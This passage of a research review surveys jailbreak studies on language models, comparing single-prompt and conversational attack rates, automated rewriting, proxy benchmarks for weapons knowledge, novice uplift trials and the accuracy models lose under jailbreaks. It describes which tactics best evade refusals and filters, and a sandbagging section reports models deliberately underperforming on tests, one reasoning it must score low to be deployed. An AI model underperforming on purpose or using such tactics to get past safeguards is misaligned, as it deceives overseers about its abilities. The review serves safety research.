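The judge was asked only about ethics, so its ratings don't measure how harmful the pseudocode was. An outline can name every stage of a dangerous process without containing a detail that anyone could use, and such a judge would still flag it. GPT-4 agreed with three engineering students on 97.5% of the responses they checked, but only about whether a response was objectionable. The pseudocode requests also differed from the prose ones in framing, not just format. All four models are well out of date, and I know of no reason to expect differences of this size today.

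### Longer conversations

In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which compared single prompts with conversations on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang gave each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 conversational attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives success rates for seven of the 15 models.

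| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Most of these models were much easier to jailbreak in a conversation than with a single prompt, but all three Amazon models were harder. The low single-prompt rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were poor predictors of their rates in conversation. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved the rate at which it was jailbroken in conversation.

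Cisco's team deliberately included single prompts that were known to work well as attacks, so the Amazon results are not odd. The table compares two sorts of jailbreak rather than plain requests with jailbreaks, and the gap between the columns doesn't cleanly measure the effect of extra turns. The rates are also shares of attacks, and each conversation contained about five attacks on average, so the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded at least once could differ.

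In conversational attacks, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. Averaged over the models, the five strategies ranged from 20.0% to 29.9%, with role-play the highest. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79.5 points.

*Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models*, from eSecurity Planet, reports that Cisco's earlier work on open models found attack success rates two to ten times higher in conversations than with single prompts. It therefore seems fairly well established that conversation usually helps an attacker, though not always, at least by Cisco's measure.

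The May study covers harms in general, and models were weakest against single prompts involving hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. Cisco has also tested models on biological weapons. Its researchers got information about these weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

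The article gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, and its headline applies the higher figure to bioweapons. The May study has the same range, number of models and five companies, so these are almost certainly its general success rates. If so, there is no published rate for biology. The guardrails of three leading assistants did fail at least sometimes on this subject, but it is unknown how often they failed or whether the information would have helped anyone. The May study also tested models without the content filters that a finished product may add, and those filters account for much of the blocking on biology.

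### Automated rewriting

Success rates vary less from model to model when a program revises the request after each failure than with any other kind of tactic. Chu and colleagues tested two such tactics, in which one language model rewrites a request for another. The two tactics succeeded 64% and 65% of the time on average, and neither fell below 41% on any of the nine models. Success rates for fixed role-play passages ranged from 0% to 100%.

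Tseng and colleagues got similar results on Gemini and GPT models with a judge that scored the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. Under iterative rewriting, every model scored at least 4.5 in each of the study's four broad crime categories, except for one score of 4.2. These models included o1 and o3-mini, which resisted the other tactics better than the rest of the GPT family did. Souly and colleagues also ranked automated rewriting among the most effective tactics. Three studies with different questions and judges therefore agree that rewriting is among the most effective tactics, and no other kind of tactic has that much agreement.

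Filters are also less effective against rewritten requests than against role-play. Chu and colleagues added Prompt-Guard, a small classifier trained to spot jailbreak text. It cut the success rate of the three role-play passages to zero, but that of the better of the two rewriting tactics only from 65% to 59%. With eight defenses running together, the rewriting tactics still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time. A rewritten request tends to read like something an ordinary user might type, so a filter has less to catch.

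Part of the rewriting tactics' advantage comes from repeated attempts. They could change each request up to 50 times, while a fixed passage got one attempt. Chu and colleagues also tested a tactic that leaves the question unchanged and collects 50 responses under different settings for how the model picks its words. On the five open models where they could run it, this tactic succeeded on 68% of questions, while the two rewriting tactics averaged 53% and 57%, so rewording showed no advantage over repetition on those models.

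The scores are also somewhat circular, since a rewriting program usually stops when its own judge gives a response a high score. If that judge makes the same mistakes as the judge that scores the final result, the success rate will be too high. This probably matters more for hazardous topics than for questions about shoplifting.

### Differences between topics

LJ-Bench sorts its questions into 76 types of crime, based mainly on California law, and groups these into crimes against people, property, society and animals. Its abstract reports that models are more susceptible to attacks involving harm to society than to those involving harm to individuals.

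The detailed results don't support this. On the Gemini models, crimes against property, which include hacking, scored highest under nearly every tactic. The most vulnerable open models did worst on crimes against people and property, and somewhat better on crimes against society, which include arms trafficking and treason. No single ranking of the four groups holds across model families.

Tseng and colleagues found that types of crime missing from earlier test sets, such as embezzlement and human trafficking, got higher scores than the familiar ones. They interpret this as a blind spot in safety testing, which may be right, since developers can train on any published test set. But models may also answer questions about embezzlement more freely because embezzlement is less alarming than bombs. The ranking of individual types is unreliable in any case, because each had only 4 to 20 questions.

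The other studies show that rates can vary widely by topic. In Cisco's conversations, 3.7% of attacks about bomb threats succeeded, compared with 61.3% of those about murder, although these figures come from only 54 and 75 attacks, respectively, spread over 15 models. In the nine-model comparison, terrorist content had the lowest average rate under jailbreaks of any category, at 37%. Models do seem to be more resistant to attacks on the gravest subjects.

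The best tactic can also depend on the topic. The tactic that did best overall in Chu and colleagues' study did worse than translation on terrorist content when used on Llama 3.1. They suggest that the model reacts strongly to certain English phrases, which the generally stronger tactic leaves in the request. So an overall ranking of tactics is a poor guide to which one a developer should worry about for weapons questions.

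### Weapons questions with and without a jailbreak

Few published tests give a recent model the same hazardous requests both plainly and under a jailbreak. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organization FAR.AI, did so with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and other terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but jailbreaks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area.

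This difference is about as large as it could be, and a tester who only asked plainly would have called the model safe. One of the jailbreaks was a public one written for the model's predecessor, and it worked unchanged. Old jailbreaks become less effective when developers train against them, as the Llama results show, but they don't become less effective on their own.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a similar weakness in an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Both figures were measured with the jailbreak in place, so the 86-point gap is a difference between models, not the effect of the jailbreak. Both tests are also better evidence of whether a model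 is willing to help with such requests than of whether it is able to.

CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US reference models did but appeared potentially more robust against jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. Because the comparison groups differ, these findings don't show that GLM-5.2 is weak against plain requests and strong against jailbreaks. But together with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused everything until someone tried a jailbreak, they are a good reason to measure how models respond to plain requests and to jailbreaks separately.

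CAISI cautions that someone who runs a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. This applies to every open-weight model in these comparisons. For these models, a low attack success rate shows only that jailbreaking is difficult, and a determined attacker has an easier way to get an answer.

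## Proxy tests for hazardous knowledge

Most testers use proxy tests to estimate whether a model could help someone make a weapon. These tests consist of safe questions whose results they take to indicate ability on hazardous ones. Testers avoid using hazardous questions directly because publishing the questions and answers would spread the hazard, and few people could grade the answers. Proxy questions are usually multiple-choice, so a program can grade them.

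### What the tests contain

The most widely used proxy test for weapons knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four possible answers, which cost over $200,000 to develop. (*Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023), which used the chemistry questions, counts 3,668 in all.)

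Academics and technical consultants worked out the stages of an attack, then wrote questions that an attacker might face at each stage. To keep the questions safe, they asked about knowledge close to the hazard. A question might cover earlier research that a dangerous project would build on, a related subject, or one component of a weapon.

At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality. Two more experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was itself sensitive, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged. Lawyers also advised on US export controls.

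SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is more practical. Its questions are about fixing problems in complex virology experiments, often with an image, and its writers tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the internet. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review from mid-2025, describes the test as much more informative about real danger than WMDP, whose questions often resemble a science quiz.

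The virology test is also harder to pass by luck than WMDP, where random guessing scores 25% on average. The virology test usually presents a list of statements and gives credit only for selecting exactly the true ones. Four statements allow 16 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 6% of the time, falling to about once in a thousand tries with ten statements. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

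LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, tests whether a model would be a useful assistant in a biology laboratory. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model must find errors introduced into published laboratory procedures. Another part, CloningScenarios, consists of long problems about copying and assembling DNA. Epoch AI questions how much ProtocolQA reveals about misuse, since an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

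GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that are meant to be "Google-proof" and are unrelated to weapons. Testers use it to measure scientific reasoning.

Epoch AI judged in 2025 that models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench, scoring too high for the tests to separate strong models. WMDP's biology questions still separate them poorly. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), from Meta, gives scores of 78.1% to 86.4% for four open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only a few points higher, at 89.9%. The same four models scored lower in chemistry, at 64.6% to 76.5%.

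Scores on the virology test have more room to rise. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4%, more than twice the experts' average, and that the other models compared scored at least 40%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best scores are probably higher now.

### How much reasoning first improves the score

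A tester can get very different scores from the same model without using a jailbreak. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as background to their main study of how much accuracy models lose under jailbreaks. They gave five Claude models undisguised questions from five tests, and ran the strongest, Opus 4.6, again at maximum reasoning effort.

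Each model answered every question under ten prompting strategies. One made the model answer immediately, while the others had it work through the question first, for example by explaining its reasoning, ruling out options or criticizing a first attempt. The gain from reasoning is the best strategy's accuracy minus the accuracy of immediate answers.

The table gives averages over the six runs, with the best score for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort in the last column. "Errors removed" is the gain divided by the share of questions the models got wrong when they answered immediately.

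| Test | Immediate answer | Best strategy | Gain (points) | Errors removed | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 85.8% | 86.9% | 1.1 | 8% | 89.9% |
| ProtocolQA | 56.6% | 63.4% | 6.8 | 16% | 66.7% |
| Virology test, text only | 56.2% | 63.7% | 7.5 | 17% | 71.9% |
| CloningScenarios | 55.6% | 72.7% | 17.2 | 39% | 97.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.7% | 78.5% | 24.7 | 53% | 92.4% |

(The virology scores are not comparable with the 57.4% for Mythos Preview, because Zhu and colleagues left out the questions with images and asked for a single answer letter.)

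Reasoning before answering raised scores less on WMDP's biology questions than on GPQA or cloning questions. The WMDP questions mostly test recall, and reasoning can't supply a fact the model didn't learn in training. GPQA and cloning questions usually require several steps, which a model can't work through if it has to answer immediately. WMDP scores had less room to rise, but that doesn't explain the smaller gain, because reasoning also removed a much smaller share of the errors on WMDP.

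The exact sizes are less certain than the order. Some of the gain from picking the best of ten strategies is luck, as with picking the best of many jailbreaks. Every CloningScenarios score is also a multiple of one thirty-third, so that test apparently had only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points.

Stronger models tended to gain more from better prompting strategies, so a tester who doesn't look for the best strategy will underestimate them the most. When models had to answer ProtocolQA questions immediately, Opus 4.6 scored 55.6%, slightly below the much older Sonnet 4 at 56.5%. With the best strategy for each model, Opus 4.6 led by 67.6% to 62.0%.

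Some published scores still come from tests that don't let the model reason before answering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a standard method for WMDP's chemistry questions, in which a program checks which of the four answers the model rates as most likely. If reasoning matters as little for chemistry as it does for biology, this method lowers the model's score only slightly. On a test like GPQA Diamond, it could lower the score by 20 points or more.

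Making a weapon takes many steps in sequence, so it probably resembles the cloning problems more than a quiz. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high WMDP score may still lack the reasoning ability to combine what it knows. WMDP therefore measures knowledge, the part of the task that better elicitation improves least.

### From a proxy score to a danger

Anyone who treats a change in a proxy score as a change in danger relies on three premises:

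- The proxy tracks hazardous knowledge.
- A prompting tactic's effect on safe questions carries over to hazardous ones.
- Better answers help a person to act.

Li and colleagues removed the most hazardous questions from WMDP, which may weaken it as a measure of hazardous knowledge. To test this, they compared how two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored on the public questions and on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on the two sets.

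The researchers then applied unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. This cut Yi-34B's score on the public biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above chance, and its score on the private questions fell to a similar level. The two scores moved together even when the researchers deliberately lowered one of them.

This is good evidence, but only for a narrow claim. Both models are weak by current standards, and the private questions covered only biology. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones, so any flaw in the format would affect both sets. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) warns that models can use shortcuts in multiple-choice questions to pick the right option without knowing the subject. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that a lower WMDP score does not prove that unlearning has fully removed a hazardous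 capability.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model that scores poorly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous. Epoch AI says much the same about biology benchmarks in general. Low scores on WMDP are therefore more informative than high ones, but they have become rare because nearly every leading model now does well on the test.

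There is less evidence that a tactic's effect carries over from safe questions to hazardous ones. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that it does. An advantage of proxy questions is that models almost never refuse them, so a change in the score reflects ability rather than willingness to answer. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7% of its chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none.

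The main weakness of proxy tests is that their questions are safe, so a model's safety training is unlikely to affect the answers much. Because of that training, a jailbroken model may still hedge or leave out figures when it answers a weapons question, and a proxy test would then overstate what the attacker gets. One way to check is to put hazardous questions to a helpful-only model, with and without the jailbreak wording, though this again requires expert graders. Another is to train a model to refuse questions on a harmless subject, so that testers can try the jailbreak against real refusals and grade the answers safely.

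Asking a model to reason first added 1 point on one safe test and 25 on another, so the effect on safe questions depends on the test. To estimate the effect on a hazardous task, a tester has to decide which safe test most resembles it. WMDP is probably the wrong choice for a task with many steps.

### Novices with and without a model

Researchers have begun to run studies with human participants to test whether better answers help people act. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using only their other resources. In a typical study, one group has a model and the internet, and a control group has only the internet. Because these studies measure a change in human performance, *BioTIER* (2026) distinguishes them from tests of what a model knows and from tests of how well it handles research tasks.

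Planning studies are the easiest to run. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Access to Claude improved the plans, and the size of the improvement contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Epoch AI objects that Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric or explain its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how good a high-scoring plan was.

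In a 2026 Anthropic trial, people wrote virology protocols, the written procedures for experiments, with and without Claude Mythos Preview. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent that could carry out tasks for them. People with Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6.

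In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave proxy tests to people as well as models. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex tasks and could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

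Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, and experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

Models helped on every task set except one, a long virology problem for which all participants received the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the usual benefit comes from finding the right source, which these participants already had.

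Novices also often scored lower with models' help than the models scored alone. On LAB-Bench, novices with help scored 42.2%, while the best model alone scored 60.5%. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a beginner will do with its help. Novices using models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely confident in an answer.

About 90% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But the participants were answering test questions for a legitimate purpose, and someone openly asking for help with a weapon would probably be refused more often.

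These tests all took place on computers. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to get results in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) investigated this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

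Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developers had turned off the models' safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without written procedures or a list of required materials, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

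The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The models appeared more helpful on the other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the model group got that far. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

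So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If access to models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The result makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave staff with no laboratory experience a hands-on task with bacteria and compared using a reasoning model with using the internet alone. Hong and colleagues list it among studies with ten or fewer participants, which is too few to settle whether the model helps.

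The disagreement is now about why the models helped so little. One explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. This fits the participants' reports, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argue that bad advice was also to blame. They re-examined the transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any laboratory work. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the model group requested the correct materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggests that most failed during the laboratory work.

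But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Those 29 may have been more careful than the rest, though, in which case the true rate for an average participant would be lower. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the errors and coped better with badly written questions. If that is right, a repeat of the trial today could well show more uplift.

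Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak dispute the tacit-knowledge explanation more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that people confuse basic technique, which a beginner can learn within weeks, with the judgment needed to diagnose a new kind of failure, which takes years to develop. They add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic technique. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected, but only about one in 15 finished the central tasks in eight weeks.

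None of these studies covers every part of a real attempt. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Epoch AI notes that skeptics consider access to equipment a major barrier, and a model's advice may do little to help someone get it. But a determined attacker might have much longer than eight weeks. There is strong evidence that models help novices answer questions and write plans, but only weak evidence that they help with laboratory work, and the only large trial used models that are now more than a year old.

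### Models that underperform on purpose

A low proxy score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines sandbagging as intentional underperformance during testing or training that hides what a model can do, often to avoid oversight. If a developer applies stricter safeguards only above a certain score, a model with a dangerous ability could avoid them by sandbagging.

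*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. The researchers' instruction caused the low score, and a developer who wanted a model to pass a hazardous-knowledge test could do the same.

Whether models sandbag for reasons of their own is more contested. In another experiment covered by *Lessons from a Chimp*, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes some sandbagging in leading models as spontaneous.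 But in the mathematics experiment, the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason to hide its ability. The experiment shows that a model can work out that a low score would serve its goal, but not how often a model would do so in an ordinary test.

Sandbagging may leave traces in the pattern of answers. When Llama-3-8B, a small open model, was told to underperform in the 2026 study, it mostly stopped choosing answers by their content and favored certain positions among the options. Two positions received 58% of its answers. A tester can check for this by shuffling the options and seeing whether the model's choices follow the content or the position. A more capable model could avoid the pattern by choosing plausible wrong answers and spreading them evenly across positions.

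Testers with access to a model's internals, not just its answers, can also use a probe, a simple program that tries to predict the correct answer from the numbers inside the model. After unlearning, Li and colleagues used one to check whether their models had lost the knowledge or were only failing to show it. They trained the probe on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the rest. It did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the knowledge was no longer there in a form that a simple probe could read. If a probe did well on a model that kept answering wrongly, the tester would have reason to suspect sandbagging.

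## How much ability a jailbroken model loses

Unlike sandbagging, which is deliberate, a jailbreak can lower a model's score by accident. The model may have to decode a disguised request, keep up a role or follow a page of extra instructions while it answers. If its answers get much worse as a result, an attacker gains little by getting past the refusal. Researchers agree that some jailbreaks make answers worse, but they disagree about whether this loss shrinks as models become more capable.

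### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, proposed a way to measure the loss. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears when it answers under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy among answered questions) / baseline accuracy

The baseline is the model's accuracy on the same questions when nothing makes it refuse. A tax of zero means the jailbroken answers are as accurate as the normal ones, and a tax of 100% means they are all wrong.

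Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right. Under a jailbreak, it answers 60% of the questions and gets 70% of those right. The tax is (80 − 70) / 80, or 12.5%. Accuracy over all the questions is 60% of 70%, which is 42%, so by that measure the model has lost (80 − 42) / 80, or 47.5%, of its accuracy. Most of the larger figure comes from refusals, which an attacker may be able to overcome by asking again. A simple formula links the two measures:

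1 − loss over all questions = share answered × (1 − jailbreak tax)

In the example, this gives 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525.

In *AgentHarm* (2024), a test in which models act as agents and carry out harmful tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lower score under a jailbreak came almost entirely from refusals. It scored 68.7% over all the harmful tasks, 16% below the 82% it scored on harmless ones. But it refused about a sixth of the harmful tasks and scored 81.9% on the rest, so its jailbreak tax, the relative drop in score once refusals are excluded, was close to zero. GPT-4o's was about 6%. Nikolić and colleagues point out that this test covered only one jailbreak and used language models to grade subjective matters, such as whether a phishing email was convincing.

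Leaving out unanswered questions has a drawback. If a jailbroken model mostly answers the easier questions, the tax will come out too low.

### Taking willingness out of the test

In 2024, Souly and colleagues ran two tests to separate jailbreaks' effect on a model's ability from their effect on its willingness to answer. They used jailbreak prompts to ask hazardous questions of a model with no safety training left, and harmless questions of an ordinary model. Neither model was likely to refuse, so worse answers would suggest that the jailbreaks had reduced the models' ability.

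Researchers tested 37 tactics on Dolphin, a model that usually answers hazardous questions when asked plainly. They applied each tactic to all 313 StrongREJECT questions and scored the answers for usefulness. The tactics that made other models most willing to respond tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

In an earlier version of the paper, which tested 27 tactics, Souly and colleagues reported that adding a jailbreak almost always lowered Dolphin's score. Ciphers and translation into Zulu brought the score close to zero because Dolphin could not understand the questions. Some tactics that changed only the style of the answer also lowered the score moderately. This is harder to explain, because Dolphin understood these requests and tried to comply, but often gave poorer answers.

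The harmless questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4o answered 171 of them under the various tactics, and those that best overcame refusals again tended to lower its score. The earlier version gives figures for GPT-4, which normally answered 78% of 168 questions correctly. Its accuracy fell below 50% when the researchers translated the questions into Hmong or Zulu, and to 35% when they used a simple cipher, only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These figures count only responses that picked one of the options, so they are comparable to a jailbreak tax, which would be 55% for the cipher.

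Part of the link between willingness and lost ability comes from how the researchers measured willingness. They searched responses for refusal phrases, so a cipher that makes a model produce gibberish scores high for willingness and low for ability. But the drops in GPT-4's accuracy don't depend on this search, and they were large for several tactics.

### Refusals on questions with known answers

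In both experiments, the model would have answered without the jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues tested jailbreaks against refusals by making models refuse questions on subjects where answers are easy to check. They used 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and competition problems from MATH, a harder set with five difficulty levels.

The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. The simplest was a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject, which made the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 refuse 99.6% of the word problems. Retraining the same model on examples of refusals made it refuse 95.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on its existing safety training. They had GPT-4o rewrite word problems to mention bombs, drug trafficking or murder while keeping the arithmetic the same, and Claude refused 92.8%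 of the rewritten problems.

Rewriting a problem can also make it harder or ruin it. To check for this, the researchers made another version of each problem with unicorns or magic potions in place of the bombs, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model could solve. Claude's accuracy on the harmless versions was its baseline.

One of these problems asked how much more one cargo worker earned than another after 20 shipments and several raises. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms. When the cargo was changed to contraband, the model refused. Under a jailbreak, it explained its reasoning in detail but misapplied some of the raises and answered 7 kilograms.

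The refusal training itself did little harm to ability. The smallest Llama model's accuracy changed by less than three percentage points on subjects it was still allowed to answer.

Nikolić and colleagues then tried eight ways of undoing the refusals. Three caused little or no loss of accuracy: overriding the standing instruction, retraining the model to answer again, and filling the prompt with example conversations. Retraining is not a prompting tactic, but its success confirms that the model still had the ability. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 94% of the word problems. Under an automated rewriting tactic, it got only about one in twelve right among those it answered, a 91% loss of accuracy. The largest loss in the study was about 92%.

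A tactic's success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. Retraining and rewriting got answers to the WMDP questions about equally often, but rewriting reduced the accuracy of those answers far more. The example conversations barely reduced accuracy but got answers to fewer than 20% of the questions.

Nikolić and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and for most tactics the larger models lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones. Losses did not reliably grow with problem difficulty, either. The worst rewriting tactic removed more than 80% of the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but even more on the grade-school ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy, although two rewriting tactics got it to answer more than 99% of the time.

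The heavy losses under rewriting are surprising because Souly and colleagues had ranked it among the most effective tactics. The losses probably occur because rewriting can change the question, which matters more for a word problem than for an open-ended question about a crime. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the program to alter only the context around the question. Under a related tactic with a similar instruction, Llama still lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest problems. Either the program changed the questions anyway, or the added context distracted the model.

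### Smaller losses in newer models

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al.) still reported large losses. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond with two jailbreaks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. Anthropic called this variation concerning because it suggests that attackers could find tactics that preserve more of the model's ability.

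In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They tried 28 jailbreaks on the five Claude models and five proxy tests described earlier, again running Opus 4.6 both normally and at maximum thinking effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's deployed safeguards, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on academic jailbreaks. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used role-play, planted instructions, computer-generated strings and similar methods.

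Unlike Nikolić and colleagues, they counted every question in the test, whether or not the model answered it:

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak / baseline accuracy)

The accuracy for each jailbreak and for the baseline comes from the best of ten question formats. The table gives the average loss over the 28 jailbreaks, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | WMDP biology | ProtocolQA | Virology test, text only | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Average |
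|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 7.7% |

The average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. More capable models lost the same or less on nearly every jailbreak, so the trend does not depend on a few unusual ones.

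An attacker will care more about how capable a jailbroken model still is than about what share of its ability it lost. Under an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking still scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Opus scored 87.3% and Sonnet scored 74.2%.

Much of the improvement comes from better reading of ciphers. Zhu and colleagues checked GPQA transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.79 between success in decoding the question and success in answering it. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, but a few remained difficult for every model. For most other kinds of jailbreak, the losses fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed small after that.

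Models also lost more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text to the question, with a rank correlation of 0.69 over all five tests and 0.85 on GPQA. The pattern held separately for ciphers and for the other jailbreaks. How unusual the text was, measured by how poorly a model could predict it, made no clear difference.

### Reasoning and long tasks

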